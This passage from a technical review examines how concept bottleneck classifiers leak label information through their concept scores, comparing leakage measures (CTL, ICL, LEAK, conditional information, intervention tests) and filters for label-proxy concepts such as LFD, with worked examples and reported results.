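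In the table, c stands for the annotated values, ĉ for the predicted scores and y for the label. The expression acc(…) is the accuracy, on held-out examples, of a new classifier trained to predict the label from the values in brackets.

| Test | Quantity | Needs annotated values? |
|---|---|---|
| Excess accuracy | acc(ĉ) − acc(c) | Yes |
| Irrelevant concepts | acc(ĉ) − chance, using only concepts unrelated to the label | Yes |
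| LEAK score | Average excess F1 as concepts join one at a time | Yes |
| Random words | acc(scores on the concepts) − acc(scores on random words) | No |
| CTL | [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y), for each concept | Yes |
| Conditional information | Label information in ĉ once c is known | Yes |
| Correction | Accuracy that c allows − the model's accuracy when given c | Yes |
| Own answers | Accuracy before − after replacing scores with the model's own yes or no | No |
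| Rounding gap | acc(ĉ) − acc(rounded ĉ) | No |

### Accuracy that the annotations can't explain

The simplest test is to train one classifier on the annotated values and another of the same kind on the predicted scores. If the second predicts the label better, the scores probably contain label information that the annotations lack. Margeloiu and colleagues used a version of this test when they compared x-ray models with an oracle.

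Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, calculated such a baseline for the bird photographs that Koh and colleagues used. Their annotated values were the original judgments of each photograph instead of the majority vote for each species. The best of their three classifiers identified the species from these values 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing among the 200 species. A standard concept bottleneck trained on the same judgments reached 58.2%, and a concept embedding model reached 67.5%.

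Leakage may not account for all of these 21- and 30-point gaps. A single online worker annotated each photograph, and some workers marked body parts that the photograph doesn't show. A yes-or-no annotation also omits legitimate detail, such as how curved a beak is. Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37% as the centre of a plausible range rather than a ceiling. The same caution applies to reviews, where the annotation "good food" doesn't distinguish decent food from superb food, a difference that matters for a star rating.

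Another version of the test keeps only concepts whose annotated values don't help predict the label, so any accuracy above chance must come from something else in the scores. Mahinpei and colleagues' digit experiment worked this way. The test should be easy to adapt to text, because a program can annotate some concepts exactly, such as "mentions a day of the week". The developer would first have to check that the concept is unrelated to the label. "Contains a number" might not be, since unhappy customers often mention how long they waited and what they paid. The result would also be only a rough guide to concepts such as "good service", where tone can affect the score more easily.

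Most vocabularies contain few completely irrelevant concepts, so the LEAK score of Debole and colleagues, who work on image models, uses every concept in the vocabulary. Computing the score takes four steps.

1. Sort the concepts by how strongly their annotated values correlate with the label, weakest first.
2. Train two linear classifiers to predict the label from the first concept alone, one on its annotated value and one on its predicted score, and subtract the first classifier's F1 score from the second's.
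3. Repeat this with the first two concepts, then the first three, and so on up to all k of them.
4. Count any negative gap as zero, add up the gaps, and divide by the largest total that the annotated values would have allowed.

In symbols,

LEAK = Σ max(gap_ℓ, 0) / (k − Σ F1_ℓ),

where ℓ is the number of concepts included so far and F1_ℓ is the score from their annotated values. Suppose that three concepts give F1 scores of 0.50, 0.60 and 0.80 from the annotated values, and 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85 from the predicted ones. The gaps are 0.20, 0.20 and 0.05, and LEAK is 0.45 / (3 − 1.90) = 0.41. The first gaps are the most informative, because weakly related concepts should predict the label badly unless their scores contain something extra. But linear classifiers can miss label information that a more flexible one would find, as with the lone service score in the earlier four-score example.

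### Random words and limits on the number of concepts

One test is to replace the concept vocabulary with random words. If the model predicts just as well, its accuracy is not evidence for the original concepts. This test needs only texts and labels. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* reports a 2023 finding by Yan and colleagues that random words can achieve similar accuracy, and treats it as a sign of how serious leakage is.

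The finding concerns images, but it should extend to text bottlenecks that score concepts by comparing embeddings, because a linear prediction layer can recover the label from enough of these scores, whatever the words mean. Developers of a text bottleneck with several hundred concepts should therefore check that it predicts the label better than one with several hundred random words before they credit the concepts with its accuracy. The test is less useful when a prompted language model scores the concepts by answering yes or no, because the model would answer "yes" for few reviews when given a word like "gravel".

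Random words work as concepts only in large numbers, so one response is to compare models only when they use equally few concepts. In 2024, Srivastava and colleagues introduced an image model called VLG-CBM and the number of effective concepts (NEC), which measures how many concepts a model uses for its predictions. The 2026 paper on mechanistic explanations extends NEC to individual decisions with the number of contributing concepts (NCC). It reports that under these limits, the best existing concept bottlenecks do substantially worse than the black boxes they are meant to match. The paper's own system, M-CBM, takes its concepts from the black box and does better than earlier bottlenecks at the same limit, though the comparison covers only images.

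Limiting the number of effective concepts (NEC) restricts leakage in the same way as a sparse prediction layer, but it doesn't measure how much each score leaks. It also fails if each score contains a lot of label information. The M-CBM paper finds that VLG-CBM, the model NEC was designed for, still leaks because its annotations depend on the image's class. CB-LLM's label-based correction creates the same problem in text.

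### Measuring the excess in bits

CTL and ICL, the two measures of Parisini and colleagues, express leakage as information. For concept i,

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)).

In the restaurant example at the beginning, the annotated food value carried 0.28 bits of information about the label, and the soft score carried at least 0.53. Dividing the difference by the label's entropy of 1 bit gives a CTL of at least 0.25 for food. A negative difference counts as zero, because a score that predicts the label worse than its annotation does suggests a poor scorer, not leakage. A model's overall CTL is the average over its concepts.

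ICL applies the same idea to pairs of concepts:

ICL_ij = max(0, I(ĉ_i; ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i) H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i; c_j) / √(H(c_i) H(c_j))).

If food and service share 5% of their information in the annotations and 20% in the predicted scores, ICL for the pair is 0.15. The overlap can increase without the scores containing any more information about the label, for example if the scorer can't tell praise for the waiter from praise for the meal.

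Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another if both measures are reliably higher for the first, or if one is higher and the other is about the same. If one measure is higher and the other is lower, their criterion doesn't determine which model leaks more.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* proposes a different quantity, the information that the predicted scores add for someone who already knows the annotated values:

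I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

To estimate it, the researchers train two classifiers to predict the label, one from the annotated values and one from the annotated and predicted values together. They adjust both classifiers' probabilities so that, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, since overconfident predictions would distort the entropy estimates. Each classifier's average log loss on unseen examples then estimates the label's entropy given that classifier's inputs.

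The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose the "good food" annotation matches a balanced label for 80% of reviews, and a bad scorer ignores the food and reports the tone of the review, which also matches the label for 80%. Both carry 0.28 bits of information about the label, so CTL is zero. But if the annotation and the score make their errors independently, the score adds 0.18 bits beyond what the annotation provides, all of it leakage. CTL misses this because the scorer lost as much legitimate information as it gained from tone. Concept accuracy would help here, since the score would match the annotation for only 68% of reviews.

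Averaging over concepts can hide leakage too. Suppose the small shift in the earlier annotation example instead affects the scores of 100 concepts whose annotations are unrelated to the label. Each score carries only about 0.01 bits about the label, so the model's CTL is about 0.01, but together the scores predict the label 89% of the time. Conditional information, which is measured over all the scores at once, would be about half a bit. It is the better measure of how much the whole bottleneck leaks, though CTL is better for finding which concept leaks.

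The evidence for the conditional measure comes mostly from synthetic numerical data in which the researchers controlled the leakage. Some features determined the annotated concepts, while others leaked into the predicted scores and also affected the label. As more features were used to determine the annotated concepts, fewer remained to leak, so the measure's estimates should have fallen. They did in nearly every setting, but some classifiers produced a steadier decline than others. Boosted decision trees were the most reliable of the three kinds tested.

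### Do CTL and ICL predict what happens under intervention?

A score can contain leaked information that the prediction layer never uses. To test whether the layer depends on it, researchers replace all the predicted scores with annotated values. Parisini and colleagues define an intervention score as

S = (accuracy of a prediction layer trained on c) − (accuracy of the model's own prediction layer when given c).

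The first term is the accuracy that the annotated values allow, so a prediction layer that is too simple for the task lowers both terms and does not count as leakage. In one comparison on synthetic tables of numbers, two models had almost the same label accuracy (99.0% and 99.1%) and concept accuracy (99.3% and 99.5%). The first model used probabilities as its concept scores and had an intervention score of zero, while the second used logits and lost 30 points. CTL and ICL correctly ranked the second model as leakier.

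Parisini and colleagues then trained models with different kinds of scores and levels of concept supervision, and correlated each leakage measure with the intervention score. Their eight settings were the bird photographs, a set of skin lesion images, and two versions each of three synthetic datasets. They also tested an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), which is computed by training small networks to predict each concept from the scores of the others.

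| Measure | Correlation across the eight settings | Birds | Skin lesions | Settings with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.49 to 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 8 |
| ICL | 0.41 to 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 5 |
| OIS | −0.06 to 0.82 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 3 |

CTL is clearly the best of the three, but a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in intervention scores, and one of 0.84 for about 70%. The weakest result comes from medical images, where reliable predictions would matter most. CTL outperformed OIS on every dataset, but OIS was slightly ahead of ICL in three of the eight settings, although Parisini and colleagues write that both of their measures outperform OIS on every dataset. They also checked models with hard scores and independent training, which by their definition should not leak. CTL and ICL were close to zero for these models, whereas OIS was not.

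The intervention score is an imperfect standard. Parisini and colleagues regard a fall in accuracy as proof of leakage in ordinary bottlenecks, but they note that leakage can go undetected when accuracy doesn't fall. Some of the disagreement between CTL and the intervention score may therefore come from errors in the intervention score. In concept embedding models, the leakier of two models can even respond better to interventions.

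The synthetic benchmark in *Measuring What Matters* includes a version of the intervention test that needs no annotated values. In its image experiments, models sort pictures of invented robots into two types, using concepts such as "has antennae". The researchers picked robots for which a correction was likely to change the prediction, then rounded the model's scores chosen for intervention to yes or no. If accuracy falls although no yes-or-no answer has changed, the model must have relied on something in the scores beyond those answers.

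For a standard bottleneck with vocabularies or annotations produced by other models, accuracy on the selected robots fell by 11.3, 7.8 and 5.2 points in three experiments. Replacing the scores with true values lowered it by 14.7, 7.8 and 5.2 points, so most of the drop came from replacing the scores at all, and little from which values replaced them. The researchers attribute the drop to leakage, which is likely but not certain. Rounding a score of 0.55 to "yes" also discards legitimate uncertainty, and the replacement scores were unusually high or low, which could by itself disrupt the prediction layer. Still, the test is promising for text because it requires only labels and access to the scores.

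A check with real bird photographs supports the same conclusion. Correcting all concepts raised the accuracy of a bottleneck trained on human annotations from 39.6% to 70.6%, but lowered the accuracy of one trained on automatic annotations from 84.8% to 44.5%. Someone who compared only the accuracies before correction would have chosen the model trained on automatic annotations. Each figure comes from a single run on 25 species.

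### When the model bypasses its concepts

A model can have very little leakage because it can make predictions without its concepts. ECBM, the design with almost no leakage in *Measuring What Matters*, uses its concept values only after someone intervenes. On concepts that annotators might list for the robots, its CTL was 0.0017 and its ICL 0.0000. When it received its own answers, its accuracy on the selected robots dropped by 6 points with these concepts and by 40 to 45 points with the automatically produced ones. The low CTL correctly indicates that the scores contain little hidden information, but it doesn't show that the predictions depend on the scores.

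The standard bottleneck, by contrast, had a CTL of about 5% of the label's entropy, yet using its own answers changed its accuracy by 0.0 points. Its prediction layer had learned from annotated values, so it had probably never learned to use the label information in the scores. CTL measures how much label information a score contains, and interventions measure how much a model depends on that information.

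Saralajew and colleagues tested for a bypass by training a new linear classifier on the concept scores and comparing its accuracy with the model's. If the model is much more accurate than the classifier, it must use information from outside the concept scores. They also trained a classifier on rounded scores to see how much information rounding removes. The table gives species accuracy on the bird photographs, averaged over three runs.

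| Annotations used in training | Model | Own predictions | New classifier, soft scores | New classifier, hard scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For each photograph | Standard bottleneck | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| For each photograph | Concept embedding | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |
| For each species | Standard bottleneck | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| For each species | Concept embedding | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |

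The concept embedding model beat the new classifier by 15.3 points in one case and 7.2 in the other. A classifier trained on the embedding model's concept vectors closed most or all of this gap, so the missing information was in the vectors, not in the scores a user would see. Text models with concept embeddings, such as LICEM, may have the same problem. The standard bottleneck's gaps were much smaller, at 1.0 and 3.6 points, and Saralajew and colleagues suggest that differences in training could explain part of them.

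The rounding gap gave mixed results. With annotations for each photograph, the gap was 5.1 points for the standard bottleneck and 13.5 for the concept embedding model, which is consistent with soft scores carrying hidden information. With species-wide annotations, the gap almost disappeared, but the hard scores alone still predicted the species for about 69% of the photographs. The label information was in the yes-or-no answers, so rounding could not remove it.

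In a third model, rounding the concept scores raised accuracy from 42.8% to 46.0%. Rounding can't add information, so the new classifier must have used the soft scores badly. A gap of a few points in either direction is therefore weak evidence about whether the scores contain hidden label information.

### Removing the evidence for a concept

Restricting the scorer's input can also help locate hidden information. Saralajew and colleagues built image models that computed each concept score from one small patch of the photograph. A linear classifier recovered the species from the scores 72% of the time when the scorer could use a wide view, 43% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, and 16% with patches of 9 by 9. Concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% with the wide view to 90.4% with the larger patches and 76.2% with the smaller ones, so some of the lost information was legitimate evidence for the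 concepts.

Even with a restricted view, the scorer often used the bird's head to score the body, wings and tail when it was trained on species-wide annotations. This happened because the head identifies the species, and the species determined the annotations.

They also blurred the body part that each concept names and measured how much the score changed. In the concept embedding model, where scores run from 0 to 1, scores fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than after blurring a random region. The scores therefore barely depended on the evidence a user would look at, yet blurring the body part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

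Both experiments are easy to repeat on text. A developer could score "good price" from only the sentences about the bill and compare that with the score from the whole review. Or she could delete those sentences and check whether the score moves towards "not mentioned". If the score stays high because the rest of the review is enthusiastic, it reflects tone. Neither experiment requires annotated values for the whole dataset, but someone has to find the relevant sentences, and the evidence for a concept like "pleasant atmosphere" may be spread over the entire review.

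### Label proxies get low leakage scores

None of these tests checks for concepts that restate the label, and such concepts do well on some of them. Suppose half of the reviews are positive, so the label has an entropy of 1 bit. The numbers in this table are invented, and the percentages show roughly how often a yes-or-no value would match the label.

| Concept | Annotated value | Predicted score | CTL |
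|---|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 0.714 bits (95%) | 0.758 bits (96%) | 0.044 |
| Mentions the food | 0.01 bits (56%) | 0.21 bits (76%) | 0.20 |

By this measure, "mentions the food" is more than four times as leaky as "positive sentiment". A developer who removed the leakiest concepts first would delete "mentions the food" and keep "positive sentiment", which restates the label. CTL is correct here, because the annotated value of "positive sentiment" already contains nearly all of the label. But a low CTL for every concept is no evidence that the explanation is informative to a user.

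The other tests also fail to detect concepts that restate the label. In the excess accuracy test, the proxy gains only one point, while the food concept gains 20. In the random-word test, a vocabulary containing "positive sentiment" would easily beat an equal number of random words, so its concepts would seem meaningful.

The raw information a score carries about the label, before subtracting anything, would at least flag the proxy. A value of 0.758 bits out of 1 is suspicious, but a concept that is only strong evidence for the label could reach it too. Vocabulary filters are meant to distinguish such a concept from a proxy.

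A proxy can also conceal leakage in other concepts if the test covers the whole bottleneck. Conditional information can't exceed the uncertainty about the label that remains once the annotated values are known. If "positive sentiment" is one of the annotated concepts and matches the label 95% of the time, at most 0.286 bits remain. At 99%, at most 0.08 bits remain. The food score could then leak heavily and hardly affect the total. LEAK is less affected because it adds the proxy, which correlates most strongly with the label, after it has measured the gaps for the other concepts.

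### When the annotations already contain the label

The tests that use annotated values depend on those values being sound, and poor annotations can make the model being tested look better. Suppose a soft score for "good price" carries 0.25 bits about the label. Careful annotators, who read only what the review says about the bill, produce values that carry 0.05 bits, so CTL is 0.20. A language model whose answers are influenced by the reviewer's enthusiasm produces values that carry 0.20 bits, so CTL falls to 0.05 even though the scorer is the same.

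The bird photographs are an extreme example. Species-wide annotations give every species its own pattern of concepts, so a classifier could look up the species from the annotated values and always be right, a baseline no model could exceed. But the standard bottleneck's 72.6% is 35 points too high when compared with the 37.5% that Saralajew and colleagues obtained from judgments of individual photographs.

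A possible sign of the problem in the same data is that the bottlenecks predict the species-wide annotations too accurately. Judgments of individual photographs agreed with those annotations in only about 82% of cases, partly because many photographs don't show the feature in question, yet the bottlenecks agreed with them in almost 95%. The bottlenecks could hardly have done this from the visible features alone, and Saralajew and colleagues conclude that such accuracy requires cues to the species.

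A developer could look for the same sign in text. If human readers agree with a language model's "good price" annotations on 80% of reviews and the trained scorer agrees with those annotations on 95%, the scorer may have learned how tone affects the annotations. It may also have learned harmless patterns, such as how the language model annotates reviews that never mention the bill, so someone would need to read the reviews on which the people and the scorer disagree.

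### Small samples and missing annotations

Information estimates from small samples tend to be too high, because chance patterns look like real ones. For a simple estimate based on counts, the average error is roughly

(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n ln 2) bits,

where r is the number of values that the score can take, s is the number of labels and n is the number of texts. With 200 reviews, two labels and a soft score sorted into ten bands, the error is about 0.032 bits. For a yes-or-no annotation it is only 0.004. The difference would appear as a CTL of nearly 0.03 in a model that does not leak at all, which is not far below the 0.044 in the invented example. With 10,000 reviews, the difference would be less than 0.001.

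Parisini and colleagues use an estimator based on the distances between neighbouring data points, which avoids sorting scores into bands but still needs enough data to be accurate. Their formula also sets negative values to zero, so random errors can't cancel out when CTL is averaged over concepts. If the errors for concepts without leakage are typically 0.02 in either direction, the average CTL will be about 0.008 instead of zero. To estimate the value that chance alone would produce, a developer can shuffle the labels among reviews that have the same annotated value and recalculate CTL, since this keeps the legitimate connection between concept and label but breaks any other.

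Estimates of conditional information can also fall below zero, which is impossible for the true quantity. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* reports a few negative estimates, all in the experiments with the smaller number of features, and attributes them to noise and limitations of the estimator.

For text, though, a shortage of annotations is probably a bigger obstacle than the choice of estimator. *Measuring What Matters* reviewed 123 papers on concept bottlenecks published since 2020 and listed the ten datasets used most often. Only one, CEBaB, consists of text. It contains about 15,000 restaurant reviews annotated for just four concepts. Four of the papers used it, while 72 used the bird photographs. The paper also describes CEBaB's annotations as noisy, incomplete and partly subjective.

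Large vocabularies require many new annotations. To test CB-LLM's 248 Yelp concepts on 500 reviews, a single annotator would have to make 124,000 judgments. Testing a random sample of 20 concepts would reduce this to 10,000, which is feasible, but could easily miss a leaking concept that the prediction layer weights heavily. It would be better to choose the concepts that contribute most to the predictions and have people annotate them without seeing the label.

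Synthetic text doesn't need annotation because its author knows the concept values in advance. The robot benchmark can produce written descriptions as well as images, with some descriptions generated from templates and others by a language model, and it can leave a chosen feature out of the text. A scorer then has no direct evidence for that concept, so any label information in its score must come from the rest of the description. But descriptions of a robot's feet and antennae don't express anger or delight, so they can't show how much the tone of a real review affects the scores.

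## Can label-restating concepts be filtered out?

Label proxies do well on leakage tests, so a developer who wants to remove them needs to filter the concept vocabulary separately. The simplest filter searches each concept for a class name. In the most demanding filter, people decide whether judging the concept amounts to doing the task. The table shows how four filters would probably treat three concepts in a review sentiment task with the classes "positive" and "negative".

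| Filter | "Positive sentiment" | "Would recommend to a friend" | "Overpriced" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for class names | Deletes | Keeps | Keeps |
| Embedding similarity to class names | Probably deletes | Probably keeps | Probably keeps |
| Correlation with the label of at most 0.60 | Deletes, if the scorer is accurate | Depends on the question | Keeps |
| Human judgment | Deletes | Depends on the question | Keeps |

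### Comparing concepts with class names

He, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *V2C-CBM*, build a concept vocabulary for images from common English words and remove every concept that contains a class name. They do this "to prevent information leakage", by which they mean label proxies. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, apply the same rule to image concepts that a language model proposed.

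A filter that removes concepts containing a class name is very easy to run and catches "positive sentiment", but it misses any proxy that uses different words, such as "satisfied customer". It can also delete good concepts. One of the AG News classes is "World", so the filter would remove "mentions the World Cup", which is evidence for sports. If the classes are star ratings from 1 to 5, they have no useful names to search for.

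Comparing embeddings catches some synonyms as well. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) embed each concept and class name with two text encoders, combine the two cosine similarities, and delete any concept that scores above 0.85 for any class. They do this because users learn nothing from an explanation like "this is a cat because it is a cat".

The filter removed ten of the 177 concepts that GPT-3 had proposed for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Seven clearly restated a label: "a cat", "a deer", "a horse", "a plane", "a car", "car" and "cars". The other three were "vehicle" (too close to "automobile"), "truck driver" (too close to "truck") and "animal" (too close to "dog"). Deleting "animal" was a mistake, since six of the ten classes are animals and the concept can't restate any one of them.

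The filter also misses some concepts that nearly name the class. In Oikarinen and colleagues' paper, an explanation for a photograph of a toy poodle includes the concept "a poodle", which leaves only the kind of poodle to be determined.

Still, the filters improved the explanations. Without any of them, the three largest weights for "automobile" were on the concepts "cars", "car" and "a car". With all of them, the largest were on four wheels and a steering wheel.

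The embedding filter probably works less well on text, because a text label is often a judgment that people can express in many ways, whereas the class of a photograph is usually an object with a few synonyms. "Would recommend to a friend" shares no words with "positive", and Moghadasi found that cosine similarity is a poor guide to sentiment. It would help to compare the concept's full definition with the question that the label answers, as Wang and colleagues do in one of their secondary measures.

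There is also no agreed threshold. Oikarinen and colleagues chose their cut-offs mainly by trial and error, and Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, still use 0.85. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses 0.9 with an encoder trained on medical images, which is not necessarily more lenient, because different encoders produce different ranges of similarity. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats the filter as optional. *CEIR* (2023) keeps class-related concepts and tags them with the class, so that the concept scores represent the image well.

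### Comparing scores with the label

A limit on a concept's correlation with the label doesn't depend on the concept's wording, so it can catch a proxy under any name. It can also separate two versions of the same concept. Suppose the scorer answers "Would this customer recommend the restaurant to a friend?" from the whole review and matches the label for 98% of the reviews in each class. The correlation is 0.96, which exceeds a limit of 0.60, so the concept fails. If the question is instead whether the reviewer explicitly recommends the restaurant, the answer might be yes for 150 of 500 positive reviews and 5 of 500 negative ones. The correlation is then 0.40, and the concept passes. "Overpriced" also passes if it applies to 150 of 500 negative reviews and 20 of 500 positive ones, which gives a correlation of −0.35.

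But a strict limit removes the most useful legitimate evidence along with the proxies. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which studies images, deliberately removes the groups of concepts with the most information about the label. This makes learning without leakage as hard and unrewarding as possible, and the paper tests whether its training method still limits leakage under those conditions. A developer who sets a very low limit creates the same conditions by accident. Under joint training, the remaining scores may then take on hidden label information, and the filter would have replaced an explanation that only restates the label with one that is unfaithful to the model.

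### Asking people or language models

Human raters can apply the definition of a label proxy directly to each concept. With three raters per concept, 20 concepts need only 60 ratings, and even CB-LLM's 248 Yelp concepts need 744. The raters should see the full scoring question as well as the concept's name.

People can still disagree about what makes a concept useful. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, present "Contains sports-specific terminology (athlete names, team abbreviations, league names)" as a feature that a practitioner can validate. Wang and colleagues use almost the same concept as an example of an explanation that explains nothing. Both descriptions are partly right, because the list in brackets makes the feature easier to check, but checking it is still close to asking whether the article is about sports.

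Butler and colleagues' method would tend to preserve a label proxy. In each round, a language model keeps the exact wording of the features with the largest weights and replaces weaker ones. The method keeps the new set if it raises accuracy in cross-validation. A label proxy should have a large weight and raise accuracy, and the selection rule does not penalize it for restating the label.

A language model could also act as the rater, which would be cheaper. But the same kinds of model propose many of the proxies, and no one seems to have measured how reliably these models recognise proxies.

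Filters for other faults don't solve the problem. *SlopShape* (2026), which distinguishes AI-generated web posts from human ones, drops features that a language model scores unreliably, including 38 with unstable scores across five runs. It also drops 11 features that respond to formatting, because the scorer received the human and AI posts in different formats. This sensibly guards against a spurious cue, but a feature such as "sounds machine-written" could pass both filters if its scores were stable. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a filter that removes irrelevant concepts, such as random words in a bird vocabulary. A label proxy would probably pass that filter too, because it is highly relevant.

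### How LFD looks for narrower concepts

Wang and colleagues try to prevent proxies while building the vocabulary. Their method, LLM-assisted Feature Discovery (LFD), works on text and repeats the following steps.

1. **Choose texts to compare.** LFD begins with a random group of texts from each class. Once these groups stop producing useful concepts, it switches to pairs of similar texts with opposite labels. The pairs are only moderately similar, because near-duplicates differ in trivial ways and very different texts have too little in common.
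2. **Propose concepts.** A language model suggests what distinguishes the texts. A lexical proposal is a search pattern that a program can apply, such as one for a final game score. A semantic proposal is a step-by-step reading procedure. The prompt also asks for concepts that cover kinds of text the vocabulary has missed.
3. **Test agreement.** Two other language models apply the definition separately. LFD discards the concept if their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, is below 0.70. Lexical concepts pass automatically, since a program gives the same answer every time.
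4. **Test the gain.** LFD keeps a concept only if it improves predictions on held-out texts beyond what the existing concepts achieve. A second paraphrase of the label should therefore fail once the vocabulary contains the first.
5. **Stop and prune.** The search ends when no proposal adds enough. LFD then deletes any concept whose removal leaves accuracy on the validation texts unchanged.

For example, LFD might pair two pizza restaurant reviews, one positive and one negative, that both discuss the crust and the delivery. If only the negative review mentions a cold pizza, the language model might propose the concept "says that the food arrived cold". Given a random group of positive reviews, it is more likely to propose a broad concept, such as "the customer enjoyed the meal".

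Wang and colleagues left the limit on correlation switched off, because they wanted to know whether these steps would keep proxies out by themselves.

### What the experiments found

The experiments covered the same ten tasks as the audit of TBM, with a balanced sample of 1,000 texts per task. Grok-4-fast-reasoning proposed LFD's concepts, and GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model applied them. LFD was compared with TBM, which also used GPT-4o-mini. The table gives balanced accuracy, with the number of concepts in brackets.

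| Task | LFD | TBM |
|---|---|---|
| Attractive advertisements (AdParaphrase) | 66.5% (22) | 54.0% (9) |
| Loan applications | 77.5% (3) | 70.0% (6) |
| AG News, science and technology | 85.5% (26) | 83.5% (9) |
| Gaslighting | 60.5% (17) | 53.0% (6) |
| AG News, sports | 88.5% (33) | 98.0% (2) |
| AG News, world | 81.0% (23) | 83.0% (4) |
| AG News, business | 75.0% (20) | 79.5% (6) |
| Consumer complaints | 56.5% (21) | 55.0% (5) |
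| Sarcasm (iSarcasm) | 57.5% (15) | 70.5% (6) |
| Deceptive reviews | 60.0% (22) | 60.5% (9) |
| Average | 70.8% | 70.7% |

Each system won five tasks. The scores come from a single split of the data and are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests test sets of about 200 texts. A score near 80% would then have a standard error of about 3 points, so several of the differences could be due to chance. A classifier trained on text embeddings, without named concepts, averaged 79.0%.

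Wang and colleagues found that LFD's concepts correlated less with the label than TBM's did. For each task, they took the highest correlation between any concept and the label. The median of these was 0.30 for LFD and 0.40 for TBM, and the maximum was 0.59 for LFD and 0.94 for TBM. The embeddings of LFD's definitions were also less similar to the embedding of the label question.

The LFD concept with the correlation of 0.59 was a search pattern for a standard biography template in loan applications. Judging by its name, it picks up a quirk of how people wrote the applications, not a paraphrase of the label. A correlation limit of 0.55 would still have removed it.

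On the hard tasks, low correlations are weak evidence that LFD avoids proxies. Even with its whole vocabulary, LFD was only 56.5% accurate on consumer complaints, so any single concept was unlikely to correlate strongly with the label. The AG News results are more convincing, because a highly predictive concept was available for sports and LFD ended up with 33 less predictive ones.

Wang and colleagues recruited 232 human raters, 38 of whom rated how much TBM's and LFD's concepts give away the answer. LFD had a better average rating on all ten tasks. The largest gaps on the five-point scale were 2.17 for world news and 1.93 for sarcasm, and TBM was more accurate on both of these tasks.

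The other 194 raters tested whether people can apply the definitions consistently. At least three of them applied each concept to the same 25 texts from the sarcasm task or the science and technology task.

| Task | Agreement between | Kappa, LFD | Kappa, TBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | People | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Sarcasm | People and a language model | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Science and technology | People | 0.68 | 0.45 |
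| Science and technology | People and a language model | 0.84 | 0.43 |

LFD has a clear advantage, but much of it probably comes from lexical concepts, which leave little room for disagreement. For five semantic concepts in the science and technology task, the average kappa was 0.75 between language models and only 0.39 between people. Two language models can therefore agree on a definition that people interpret differently.

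Wang and colleagues report that none of TBM's concepts reached a kappa of 0.70 between GPT-4o-mini and the DeepSeek model. This is surprising for "mention of athlete or sports team", since GPT-4o-mini's answers matched the sports label for about 97% of the articles. A kappa below 0.70 would mean that the two models disagreed on more than 15% of articles, so the DeepSeek model's answers would have to differ from the label on at least 12%, which seems high for such a simple question. The low agreement may partly reflect how the DeepSeek model interpreted TBM's answer options, in which case the comparison is unfair to TBM.

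### Could a proxy still pass?

The pairs with opposite labels don't rule out proxies. Wang and colleagues argue that only a local cue can explain the difference between two similar texts, but "the reviewer is satisfied" correctly distinguishes every such pair, while "the food arrived cold" distinguishes only a few. The required format also does little to exclude proxies, because someone can write a step-by-step procedure for the task itself: list the praise, list the complaints, and answer "yes" if the praise outweighs them.

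The agreement test removes proxies for the label when the task is hard, but not when it is easy. Suppose two language models each judge "expresses positive sentiment" in line with the label for 95% of reviews, and make their errors independently. They agree on 90.5% of reviews, so kappa is 0.81 and the concept passes. If each model matches a sarcasm label for only 70% of texts, they agree on 58% of texts and kappa is 0.16, so the concept fails.

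A limit on correlation has the opposite weakness, since it misses proxies that the models judge badly. The two tests could work well together. If a concept is a pure restatement of a balanced label, and two equally accurate models make independent errors, then

κ = ρ²,

where ρ is each model's correlation with the label. A kappa of 0.70 requires a correlation of at least 0.84, which is far above a limit of 0.60. No pure proxy could pass both tests under these assumptions. But if both models make the same mistakes about sarcasm, they can agree with each other while matching the label poorly, and the proxy passes. The gap between language models and people on LFD's semantic concepts suggests that models do share some mistakes.

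The test for gain can't exclude a proxy that is proposed first, because there are no existing concepts to compare it with. LFD is also most vulnerable to proxies at this stage, because it compares random groups instead of matched pairs, and Wang and colleagues note that the first one to three concepts usually capture the dominant signal. If "positive sentiment" entered then, "good food" and "slow service" would add little to it and might fail the test. Pruning would also tend to keep the proxy, since removing it would cause the largest loss of accuracy.

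A very short vocabulary would be a warning sign. Of the ten tasks, the loan applications had LFD's shortest vocabulary (three concepts) and its most highly correlated concept. That concept doesn't look like a proxy, but the result shows how one strong early concept could leave little for later ones to add.

### When many permitted concepts add up to the label

A limit on each concept doesn't limit what the whole vocabulary reveals. In balanced data, a concept that applies to half of the texts and has a correlation of 0.60 matches the label 80% of the time. If five such concepts make independent errors, the majority is right with probability

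0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.94.

Lowering the limit on each concept's correlation with the label only increases the number of concepts needed to recover the label. At a correlation of 0.30, each concept matches the label 65% of the time, and a majority vote of 21 concepts is right 92% of the time. Real concepts rarely make independent errors, so these figures are optimistic.

A set of concepts that together predict the label well may be a good explanation. If the five concepts concern the food, the service, the price, the atmosphere and the waiting time, the model has split the overall verdict into judgments that a user can check. Any accurate concept bottleneck needs concepts that together predict the label well, so limiting how well they do this would limit the model's accuracy.

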